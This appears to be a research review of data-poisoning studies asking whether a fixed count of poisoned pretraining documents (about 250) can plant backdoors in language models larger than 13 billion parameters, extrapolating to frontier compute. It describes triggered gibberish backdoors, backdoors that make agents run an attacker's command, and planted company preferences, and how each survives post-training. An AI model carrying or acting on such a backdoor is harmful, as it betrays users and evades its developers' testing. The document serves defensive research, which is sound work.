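# Testing whether a fixed number of poisoned documents can backdoor language models larger than 13 billion parameters

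## The fixed-count finding and its distance from frontier models

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are billions of numerical settings. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each batch to make its predictions slightly better. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Post-training then uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent.

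Anyone can publish a web page, and that page may end up in a language model's training data. In data poisoning, an attacker exploits this by placing chosen text in the training data to change how the model behaves. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns in particular about backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a particular string or some other feature. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor.

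The poison count is the number of poisoned documents in a training set, and the poison rate is the share of the training tokens that those documents make up. For example, 250 documents of 1,680 tokens each contain 420,000 tokens. The attacker does the same work to produce them whether the training set has 12 billion tokens or 260 billion, but the poison rate is 0.0035% in the first case and 0.00016% in the second.

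### From a percentage to a count

Earlier research on poisoned pretraining usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, whatever the size of the model, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites a 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues that used 0.1%.

The convention of measuring poisoned text as a proportion of the training data makes sense if clean text dilutes its effect. It also fits some attackers, who would control a share of a source rather than a set number of pages. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that an attacker could potentially manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which Souly and colleagues translate into about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset.

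But training sets grow with models, so an attacker who had to poison a fixed percentage of the data would need far more documents for a larger model. At 1,680 tokens per document, 0.1% of 12 billion tokens is about 7,000 documents. For 260 billion tokens it is about 155,000, and for 18 trillion tokens, a plausible training set size for a frontier model, it is roughly 11 million. If attacks did require a fixed percentage, large models would be safe from nearly all attackers, because few could write and place that much text.

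If the number of poisoned documents needed is fixed, attacks get relatively easier as training sets grow. Each page a developer adds is one more place where poisoned text could enter, while the attacker needs no more documents than before. But a low count removes only one obstacle, the need to write many documents. Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting text they control into a training set, and that they must also design attacks that survive post-training and the developer's defences.

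In 2025, Souly and colleagues reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of every size they pretrained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor makes a model produce gibberish when the trigger appears in its input. It worked about equally well at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

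Anthropic, which carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says in its summary that it is unclear how far the trend will hold as models grow, and whether it holds for more complex behaviours such as inserting flaws into code or bypassing safety guardrails.

### The threshold count and four ways it could move

The threshold count, written N*, is the smallest number of poisoned documents at which a given backdoor reliably works in a given model. Even in the same model, a backdoor that produces gibberish may have a different threshold from one that unlocks harmful answers. Researchers also have to choose a cut-off for "reliably". Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a stretch of text is, by more than 50. By that standard, 100 documents failed at every model size and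 250 succeeded, so N* for the backdoor they tested lay somewhere between the two.

Let D stand for the number of tokens in the training set. As D grows, N* could do any of four things.

The number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a model could stay constant above 13 billion parameters. We would expect this if a model learns a backdoor after seeing it a certain number of times and training on clean text does little to weaken it. Ordinary web text rarely contains the trigger, so training on more of it may leave the backdoor intact.

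The required count could grow slowly, such as with the logarithm of D or with D raised to a small power. Clean text would then dilute the poison only weakly. In the equations Souly and colleagues fitted to their fine-tuning results, the required count rises with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. For Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, their equation implies that increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds between three and four poisoned examples to the number needed for a given success rate. Their fit to a set of pretraining experiments showed no effect of dataset size.

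The threshold could grow in proportion to the amount of training data, D, as the old percentage assumption implies. The 2025 runs contradict this within the range they covered. The threshold was above 100 documents for the 600-million-parameter model. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on nearly 22 times as much text, so proportional growth would have put its threshold above 2,100, but 250 documents were enough. Proportional growth could still begin somewhere above 13 billion parameters.

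N* could instead fall. Larger models learn more from each example, which might more than offset the extra clean text. Souly and colleagues cite Bowen and colleagues, who concluded in 2024 that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning, and they expect susceptibility to keep rising as models and datasets grow together.

In the main 2025 runs, model size and training data increased in step, so a flat threshold could mean that neither matters much, or that dilution raises N* while faster learning lowers it by a similar amount. Both explanations fit the results up to 13 billion parameters, but they may imply different thresholds for larger models, because the two effects would cancel only while size and data grow in the same proportion. Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller model sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and attack success changed little. This is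 some evidence against a large cancellation and makes it more likely that neither size nor data matters much, but a fourfold range of data at a fixed size is small compared with the gap between these models and frontier models.

### How far away the frontier is

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into a training run, gives a single yardstick for that distance. As Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains, a model's prediction error falls along a predictable curve as parameters, data and compute increase, and much of the theory of scaling is about how to divide a fixed budget of compute between the first two. The usual approximation, which appears for example in *Scaling laws as governance clocks*, is

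C = 6 × parameters × tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and then working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

The smallest model in the 2025 study has 600 million parameters, and its standard training run of 12 billion tokens took about 4.3 × 10^19 operations. The largest has 13 billion parameters, and its run of 260 billion tokens took about 2.0 × 10^22. The tested range spans a factor of about 470, which is wide for an experiment of this kind but still ends well short of some old models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so by the same formula it took about 3.2 × 10^23 operations, some 15 times as many as the largest poisoned model.

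The most useful figure for current models comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by Anthropic's chief science officer. In it, Kaplan published the company's record of pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text before any reinforcement learning. He also wrote, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used less than 10^26 operations. That limit is about 5,000 times 2.0 × 10^22.

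That number is round and could be too high or too low. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, quotes Anthropic as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less", and reports a clarification that the total includes post-training. Pretraining alone, the stage that Souly and colleagues poisoned in their main runs, therefore used less than the total. Post-training has become a substantial part of the work. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical pretraining loss while their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140. The number could also be too low for some models, since "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the largest Claude models may have exceeded the threshold, and reasons from a hypothetical 3 × 10^26 operations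 for one of them. That figure would put the gap near 15,000.

A single ratio also doesn't show how the models differ, since two models can use the same compute and have little else in common. Frontier models differ from the tested ones in size, tokens per parameter and architecture, and each difference could move the threshold for a different reason.

**Size.** The main runs used about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call this ratio Chinchilla-optimal, after a DeepMind model whose developers worked out in 2022 how to get the lowest prediction error from a given amount of compute. At this ratio the formula becomes C = 120 × parameters², so a model trained with 10^26 operations would have about 910 billion parameters and a training set of about 18 trillion tokens. A 5,000-fold gap in compute is thus a 70-fold gap in both parameters and data. The table starts from the 250 documents that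 worked at 13 billion parameters and shows how many would be needed at the larger size under each hypothesis. The exponents for slow growth and for decline are illustrations, not estimates.

| If N* ... | Documents needed at 18 trillion tokens | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|
| stays constant | 250 | 0.0000023% |
| grows slowly, as D^0.1 | about 380 | 0.0000035% |
| grows faster but less than proportionally, as D^0.5 | about 2,100 | 0.000019% |
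| grows in proportion to D | about 17,600 | 0.00016% |
| falls, as D^-0.1 | about 160 | 0.0000015% |

The difference between 160 and 380 documents matters little to a defender, because one determined person could produce either number. The difference between those figures and 17,600 matters more. But even 17,600 is a tiny fraction of the 11 million documents that a 0.1% rate would imply, so a return to proportional growth above 13 billion parameters would not restore the old view that larger models are safer. That would require the number of poisoned documents needed to grow faster than the training data.

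Developers do not all train on 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. Nesov, an outsider, guesses that the Claude Opus 4 models used about 60, with 450 billion active parameters, which implies 27 trillion tokens and 7 × 10^25 operations. That estimate fits under Anthropic's stated ceiling. The 2025 runs covered ratios from 10 to 40, but only the models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters were trained at ratios other than 20.

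A higher ratio of tokens to parameters puts more clean text around the poison without making the model larger. With compute held at 10^26, moving from 20 to 60 tokens per parameter shrinks the model to about 530 billion parameters and increases the training set to about 32 trillion tokens. If N* doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, it stays the same. If N* has stayed flat because larger models learn faster, it should rise, since the poison is more diluted and the model is smaller.

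Souly and colleagues pretrained dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, so only some of its parameters are active for each token. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* puts the ratio of active to total parameters at roughly 1 to 8 for GPT-4 and about 1 to 30 for Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

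The compute formula counts only the active parameters of such a model, so its "size" can mean either its active or its total parameter count. Nesov's guess for Opus 4 includes eightfold sparsity, so a model with 450 billion active parameters would have 3.6 trillion in total. That is 35 times the size of the largest poisoned model of 2025 by active parameters and nearly 280 times by total parameters. Nobody can determine from dense models of any size which count, if either, governs how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs.

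## Pretraining runs with a fixed poison count, 600 million to 13 billion parameters

The main evidence for a constant threshold comes from one set of pretraining runs. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, each with a known number of poisoned documents in its data, and tested them throughout training to see when a backdoor formed. When the results came out in October 2025, the AI Security Institute called the study the largest of data poisoning to date in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*.

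### The design

The researchers trained dense models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. At each size, they trained separate models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training data.

Earlier work could not have separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, but all on the same 100 billion tokens. Because the dataset size was fixed, a given percentage of poison was always the same number of tokens, so the attack's success could have depended on either one.

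Increasing the dataset with model size solves that problem, but size and data then change together. Including the extra runs of the two smaller models on half and double the data, there are eight combinations of model and dataset. Each combination has three poison counts, which makes 24 configurations. Every configuration was trained with three random seeds, since otherwise identical runs can turn out differently by chance.

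Limited compute probably explains why the extra datasets stop at 2 billion parameters. The 72 runs took about 2.5 × 10^23 operations by the usual formula for training compute, roughly 80% of what GPT-3 took, and the nine largest models account for more than 70% of that. Adding runs with half and double the data at 13 billion parameters would have nearly tripled the total.

### A backdoor that researchers can measure before post-training

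The gibberish backdoor comes from Zhang and colleagues and is more a nuisance than a danger. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could test for it in a partly trained model.

Gibberish is easy to recognize at any stage of training, so the researchers could test each model at regular intervals and plot its learning curve. Most backdoors that people worry about can't be measured this way. A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it is given, harmful or not. It hasn't learned to refuse, so a backdoor that switches off refusals would make no visible difference. Researchers would have to finish pretraining each model and then put it through safety training before they could measure the backdoor. According to Anthropic, backdoors that insert flaws into code have a similar drawback, because measuring them reliably requires first fine-tuning the model to write code.

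They used 300 openings of ordinary texts. A model continued each opening with and without the trigger at the end, and the researchers compared the perplexity of the continuations. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the successive tokens in a passage of n tokens, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A passage has a perplexity of 50 if every token in it had a probability of one in 50. Zhang and colleagues explain that a perplexity above 100 means the average token had a probability below 1%. Ordinary continuations had a perplexity of about 25 to 50 in the smallest model and under 30 in the two largest. Souly and colleagues set their cut-off at a rise of 50 because they considered the text noticeably degraded by any larger rise.

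This score is an average over prompts, not an attack success rate. A rise of 240 could mean that all 300 continuations became fairly strange, or that some became complete nonsense while others stayed normal. An attacker or defender would want to know which. For the threshold count, "reliably works" therefore means only that the mean passed a cut-off.

### 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded

The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded with 250 for every combination of model and dataset. With 250 documents, every average rise in the main comparison between model sizes was above 200, four times the cut-off, by the end of training.

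The percentage of poisoned text can't by itself explain which attacks worked, because some attacks failed at a higher percentage than others that succeeded on a model of the same size. In the 600-million-parameter model trained on half the usual amount of data, 100 poisoned documents made up 0.0028% of the text and had no effect. When a model of that size was trained on double the usual amount, 250 documents made up only 0.0018% of the text, and they worked. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one attack failed at 0.0008% and another succeeded at 0.0005%. The difference is much larger between model sizes, as the share that worked at 13 billion parameters was about a seventeenth of the share that failed in the smallest model.

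The table gives the results for 250 documents on the standard datasets. The last two columns are approximate readings from Anthropic's published charts.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate | Poisoned documents seen when the backdoor appeared | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 150 to 250 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 100 to 200 | 410 to 520 |
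| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 100 to 125 | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 100 to 125 | 400 to 500 |

### The learning curves

The claim that model size makes no difference looks strongest with 500 poisoned documents. All four models showed almost no effect for the first fifth to quarter of training. Their curves then climbed steeply together and ended between about 355 and 460, overlapping so much that the sizes are hard to tell apart.

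With 250 documents, the results did differ by model size. The 2-billion-parameter model started to produce gibberish first, about 45% of the way through training, followed by the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models at 55 to 60%. The smallest model showed almost no effect until about 75%, and it finished near 240, while the others finished at 400 or more. It passes the test, but its backdoor is about half as strong as the others' on this scale.

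The most likely explanation is that 250 documents were barely enough for the smallest model, and that training ended while its backdoor was still forming. With 500 documents, it caught up and finished slightly above the two largest models. So a small model seems able to learn this behaviour, but it needs to see more examples first.

The number of poisoned documents a model had seen when its backdoor appeared shows the same pattern. It was about 150 to 250 for the smallest model and 100 to 125 for the two largest. If N* behaves the same way, it fell slightly between 600 million and 7 billion parameters and then levelled off. The term "near-constant" in the paper's title describes this fairly, but "independent of model size" would be too strong.

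How much of this is due to size and how much to data? Two comparisons help.

The 600-million-parameter model with double data was trained on 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model with half data was trained on 20 billion. The larger model has more than three times as many parameters, yet it learned the backdoor after somewhat fewer poisoned documents. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of size in the experiment, but the ranges overlap and each configuration has only three seeds.

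The evidence for an effect of model size is therefore weak. The evidence on the amount of clean data is stronger and extends to the largest model. Nobody varied the dataset at 13 billion parameters, but the different poison counts varied the dilution. With 500 poisoned documents, one appeared every 520 million tokens on average, and with 250, one appeared every 1.04 billion. The backdoor took hold after nearly the same number of poisoned documents in both cases, so doubling the clean text between them made little difference. In the two smaller models, that number also stayed about the same whether the dataset was half, equal to or double the normal size.

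The heights of the curves are less reliable than their timing. For the 2-billion-parameter model on standard data, one of Anthropic's chart descriptions gives a perplexity increase of 410 to 520, but another gives a total perplexity of only about 200 to 320 after the trigger. The smallest model also reacted to the trigger at the very start of training, with a perplexity of 200 to 350, before it could have learned much from the poison. An unfamiliar string is probably enough to disrupt a barely trained model's predictions. That reaction faded, and it never returned in the runs with 100 poisoned documents, which is good evidence that the poison caused the later rises in other runs.

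### Between 100 and 250

No model was trained on 150 or 200 poisoned documents, so the experiment only gives a range for the threshold N*. The threshold could more than double between the smallest model and the largest without changing any of the results, and even a slow increase would matter if it continued over a much larger range of model sizes.

The learning curves are useful for comparing model sizes, but they can't reliably narrow the bracket, because the number of poisoned documents a model has seen when it picks up the backdoor may not be enough for a full run. The 13-billion-parameter model picks up the backdoor after 100 to 125 documents in a run with 250. The 125th document arrives about halfway through that run, but it would arrive at the end of a run with only 125. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the parameters, as training goes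 on. In separate fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues found that more poisoned documents were needed at a lower learning rate. Their description of the pretraining runs gives neither the learning rate nor the batch size, so there is no good way to correct for this.

Three seeds per configuration is also a small sample. If all three runs succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level. Pooling all 24 runs with 250 poisoned documents raises that lower bound to 88%, but pooling assumes that model size and training data make no difference, which is the question being tested. To add seeds, an outside team would have to rebuild the setup, because Souly and colleagues released neither code nor data.

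### One simple behaviour, and no post-training

Producing gibberish is about the simplest behavior a backdoor can trigger. The model only has to stop writing sensible text when the trigger appears, and nothing it writes afterwards needs to be correct. Inserting a working flaw into a program requires much more. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, concludes that the fixed-count result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

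In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 250 poisoned documents to try to implant a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command. After post-training, the backdoor never worked in models of 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, with one seed each. They used a harder behaviour and also added post-training, so their result can't show which of the two made the difference.

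Souly and colleagues did not post-train any of the 72 models, and they say they have not assessed whether such backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Earlier work by Zhang and colleagues offers some evidence that a gibberish backdoor can. They tested poison rates down to 0.0001%, or about 100,000 tokens, and found that the backdoor clearly survived post-training from 0.001% upwards, or about 1 million tokens. The bracket of 100 to 250 documents corresponds to 168,000 to 420,000 tokens, which lies between those two figures. The results agree reasonably well, given that the experiments used different poisoned documents and different measures of success. However, 250 documents contain less than half the poisoned text that Zhang and colleagues needed for a clear effect after post-training.

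Both teams added their poisoned documents directly to the training data. A developer would normally filter web text first, and Zhang and colleagues think a filter based on perplexity might catch gibberish. N* is therefore the number of poisoned documents that reach the model, and an attacker might have to publish many more.

### Beyond 13 billion parameters

Souly and colleagues write in their paper that "attacks do not become harder as models scale up; instead, they become easier". They base this partly on an argument that the number of places where poison could enter is growing, rather than on measurement. Anthropic is more cautious in its summary, calling the trend in larger models unclear.

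The evidence better supports the more cautious version of the claim. The two largest models have almost identical learning curves, as expected if the threshold is constant. But they differ by less than a factor of two in both parameters and data, so a slow trend in either direction would be very hard to see.

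## Pretraining runs that fixed the poison rate, and what post-training did to the size trend

The 72 runs ended with pretraining, so they can't show whether larger models retain a backdoor better or worse than smaller ones after post-training turns them into assistants. In 2026, two teams tested this by pretraining models of several sizes with a fixed poison rate, instead of a fixed poison count, and then post-training them on clean data. The larger models ended up far more compromised than the smaller ones in one study, but less compromised in the other.

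### A backdoor that strengthened with size

Hu and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison. Their backdoor makes an agent run an attacker's command, and they tested for it after each of three stages of clean post-training. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The second was training on pairs of better and worse answers, and the third was reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program can grade.

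For each test, the researchers gave a model about 1,000 requests containing the trigger and sampled 32 answers to each. They counted a request as a successful attack if the command appeared in at least one answer. The table gives averages over three seeds, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Success before post-training | Success after post-training |
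|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 167 | 8.0% (3.0 to 11.7) | 13.1% (0.5 to 30.6) |
| 1.7 billion | 59 | 2.9% (1.8 to 4.8) | 51.9% (24.4 to 83.5) |
| 4 billion | 25 | 30.2% (1.3 to 85.0) | 92.7% (87.9 to 96.7) |

Models trained without poison never produced the command. On a single attempt, the poisoned models' success rates after post-training were 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9%, from smallest to largest. The gap between the smallest and largest models is narrower in percentage points on this measure, but the largest model's rate is about 70 times the smallest's instead of 7 times. The attack also succeeded more often with every 4-billion-parameter seed than with any seed at either smaller size. With three seeds, the difference between the largest model and the others is fairly convincing, but the 1.7-billion-parameter results vary too much to show the shape of the curve.

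Like Zhang and colleagues' models, all three were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the poison rate from that of the poison count, which was roughly half a million short documents. It suggests that the same amount of this poison has more effect on a larger model when the amount of clean text stays the same, which would lower the threshold count as models grow. But developers usually train larger models on more data, and these runs don't show whether the extra data would raise the threshold again.

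Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their 4-billion-parameter model. That is a long extrapolation from three model sizes, particularly since the trend appeared only after post-training.

### Where the trend came from

Before post-training, the middle model had the lowest success rate, and the rates for the largest model's three seeds ranged from almost zero to 85%. After supervised fine-tuning, the average rates were 14.2%, 55.9% and 92.0%, and the two later stages barely changed them.

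Post-training contained no poison, so it can't have taught the models the attacker's command. It more likely enabled them to use what they had learned in pretraining. Before post-training, the models didn't know the chat format and scored about zero on ordinary command-line tasks, so they could have learned to associate the trigger with the command and still failed the test. In one 4-billion-parameter seed, the attack succeeded on only 1.3% of requests before post-training, but afterward it succeeded on at least 87.9% in every seed of that size.

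The early test was so insensitive that the final results have two possible explanations. The larger models may have learned the backdoor better in the first place, or all three may have learned it and fine-tuning erased more of it from the smaller ones, which had been trained on many more tokens per parameter.

Research on forgetting gives the second reading some support. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that small models trained for a long time have little spare capacity, so they overwrite old information when they learn something new. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that the longer a model was pretrained, the more fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate damages what it has learned.

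However, the clearest cases in both papers used far more than 167 tokens per parameter. Marek and colleagues' saturated model had been trained on about 17,000 tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues saw longer pretraining harm the final performance of a 1-billion-parameter model only beyond 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, and they saw no such harm in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Tokens per parameter seem unlikely to account for the whole difference between 13% and 93%.

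Extra runs by Hu and colleagues give conflicting evidence on this. They used a second trigger, a rare string, which worked much less well than the ordinary string used for the results above. With the rare string, the main runs at 0.1% poison had success rates of 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5% after post-training, from the smallest model to the largest. The researchers then trained the two smaller models on about 25 tokens per parameter with 50,000 poisoned documents, a tenth of the original count. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate rose to 20.8%, higher than with any of its three seeds in the main runs, as we would expect if long pretraining had been weakening the backdoor. But the 600-million-parameter model's success rate fell to 0.6%. Each of these extra runs had one seed, so either result could be due to chance.

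### Smaller doses

This study's low-dose result looks most relevant to the question of a fixed number of poisoned documents. With 2,500 of them, or 0.0005% of the training tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model still produced the command on 1.4% of requests after post-training. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger.

This result also comes from the rare-string trigger, so it should be compared with the 20.0% that the same seed reached at the full dose, not with 92.7%. An intermediate dose of 50,000 documents gave 0.8%, so twenty times as much poison appeared to have slightly less effect. Hu and colleagues attribute this to noise in single-seed runs. A second set of test prompts gave the same ordering, with 1.7% at the lower dose and 0.4% at 50,000 documents, but it tested the same two models and so can't rule out an unlucky training run.

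A success rate of 1.4% means that 14 in every 1,000 requests succeeded when each was attempted 32 times. On single attempts the rate was 0.07%. The low-dose run is decent evidence that a trace of the backdoor can survive post-training, but these rates are too low to say that the backdoor "reliably works", so the run doesn't show that the threshold count is near 2,500.

For the ordinary-string trigger, the threshold in the 4-billion-parameter model lies somewhere between 250 documents, which had no effect in a single run, and about 500,000, which nearly always worked. The upper bound is about 2,000 times the lower one, compared with 2.5 times for the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues.

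Document counts from the two studies aren't directly comparable either. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, against 1,680 in the 2025 study, so their 250 documents held only about an eighth as much poisoned text. Their runs with 2,500 documents held a more similar amount, but with the ordinary-string trigger those runs also ended at 0.0% in the two smaller models. This suggests that the harder behaviour or the post-training also affected the result.

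The runs with 50,000 poisoned documents come closest to repeating the 2025 design, because that number stayed fixed while model size and training data grew together, at about 25 tokens per parameter. The success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. Hu and colleagues write that success rises with size "across every configuration", but in this series it rose and then fell. Each size had only one seed, which is too few to establish whether success rises, falls or stays flat as models grow.

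### A preference that faded with size

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) mainly studied how planted text gets through the filters that developers apply to web data. They also pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to see how such text affects them. Their poison consisted of short passages that favoured one company over a competitor. It had no trigger and was meant to make the model share that preference whenever the two companies came up.

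The researchers trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, at poison rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. Because larger models were trained on more data, the largest was trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest at each rate. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model assigned to pairs of answers that differed only in which company they favoured. Clean models gave the answer favouring the attacker's chosen company the higher probability a little over half the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that share.

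| Parameters | Added at 0.001% | Added at 0.01% | Added at 0.1% | Added at 0.1%, after fine-tuning | Share surviving at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

At the highest poison rate, the poison's effect before fine-tuning was almost the same at every model size. Supervised fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data then removed more of the effect from larger models, so the share that survived fell from about 40% to under 15% as model size increased. The same decline appeared with poison written in two other formats.

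### Does this contradict a fixed count?

Before fine-tuning, the poison rate alone doesn't determine the effect. At 0.1%, the effect is about the same at every model size, but that looks like a ceiling, since even 20 times as much poison never added much more than 20 points. At 0.001%, where the effect can still grow, it nearly quadruples from the smallest model to the largest.

The amount of poison predicts the shift in preferences much better. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were both trained on somewhat under 300,000 tokens of poison, and their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. At ten times those rates, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. In each comparison, the larger model was trained on about the same amount of poison but about 11 times as much clean text.

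Across all 15 results, ordered by number of poisoned tokens, the shift rises from 3 points to about 20 and never drops by more than 1.7 points from one result to the next. The largest gap between results with similar amounts of poison is between the 150-million-parameter model at 0.01%, which shifted by 16.0 points, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model at 0.001%, which was trained on slightly fewer poisoned tokens and shifted by only 11.2. That gap may reflect dilution, but the test used only 20 held-out pairs of answers for each of three pairs of companies, so a difference of a few points may be due to chance.

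These results extend the 2025 pattern to smaller models and to a behaviour without a trigger. They also share its main weakness, which is that model size and training data grew together, so their effects could have cancelled out.

The pattern no longer holds after fine-tuning. With just under 300,000 tokens of poison, the 65-million-parameter model kept a shift of 5.5 points and the 709-million-parameter model kept 1.5. With ten times as much poison, they kept 7.4 and 2.7. Adding poison made little difference in the largest model, where the remaining shift was between 2.3 and 3.3 points across a hundredfold range of doses. If this held for backdoors, the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a fine-tuned assistant would rise with model size, and for some models no realistic number would be enough.

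There is good reason to doubt that results for backdoors extend to planted preferences. A backdoor's trigger rarely appears in clean text, but any example that teaches a model to compare things fairly works against a planted preference, and larger models may learn better from such examples.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, studied a more direct conflict between false claims and facts a model had already learned. They needed poisoning ratios of 50 to 100% during continued pretraining to flip more than 55% of the model's answers. Those ratios are far higher than 0.001% of a whole dataset, but the result fits the idea that the proportion of poison matters when clean text addresses the same question.

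Competition can't fully explain the decline, though, because the larger models in Graf and colleagues' study were also pretrained on more clean text about the companies, with little visible effect. If competition is part of the explanation, it must happen mostly during fine-tuning. The simplest test would be to plant the same preference in two models, one with a trigger and one without, and fine-tune both the same way.

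Untriggered behaviours can survive post-training in a model five times larger than any in Graf and colleagues' study. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Post-training dampened the effects on the models' own behaviour but didn't remove them. The researchers tested only one size, so their result doesn't show how the effects change with model size.

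### Earlier evidence on persistence

Studies before these two also disagreed about the effect of model size. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) planted backdoors by fine-tuning pretrained models and found that later safety training often failed to remove them. Souly and colleagues summarize its size result as greater persistence in larger models, but point out that the backdoors didn't come from pretraining. Zhang and colleagues did poison pretraining, at a rate of 0.1%, and three of their four attacks survived post-training, all but a backdoor meant to switch off refusals. Only one attack, which made a model repeat its private instructions, clearly worked better in larger models. An untriggered attack on the models' preferences and factual beliefs also survived, but showed no clear size trend up to 7 billion parameters. As in Hu and colleagues' runs, the smallest models had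 the most tokens per parameter.

Studies of ordinary forgetting don't settle which trend to expect. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to each question before and after post-training, correcting for lucky guesses. Larger models forgot less during instruction tuning, which fits Hu and colleagues' results better than Graf and colleagues'. But *CapTrack* (2026) reports no consistent relationship between size and forgetting, and attributes the differences mainly to the training objective, the data and the capability tested. If that is right, the opposite trends are not very surprising, because they come from different behaviours and different post-training recipes.

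### Why an experiment should measure twice

The number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a model can differ before and after post-training, so neither measurement can safely substitute for the other. If only the pretrained models had been tested, one of Hu and colleagues' largest models would have appeared nearly clean, and Graf and colleagues' largest model would have appeared as badly poisoned as their smallest. Testing only the finished models can't distinguish a backdoor that never formed from one that formed and then faded. This distinction matters for extrapolation because whether a backdoor forms depends on how models learn from rare examples, while whether it fades depends on the developer's post-training, which varies from model to model.

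A backdoor that seems to be gone may also come back. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), small models learned an artificial grammar and then trained on text with some of its rules removed. They soon stopped producing text that used those rules, but for much longer they could still interpret the rules and use them to make predictions. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that further fine-tuning can make an aligned model revert towards its pretraining behaviour, and that this tendency grows with model size and the amount of pretraining data. If poison behaves the same way, a large model that passes its final test could become less safe when a customer fine-tunes it.

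Graf and colleagues' comparison of probabilities would suit the first measurement as well as the gibberish test does, because it doesn't require the model to follow instructions. The second measurement takes little compute at this scale. For Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, all three stages of post-training together took about 6% as much processor time as pretraining.

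## Theory and memorization experiments on whether clean data dilutes poison

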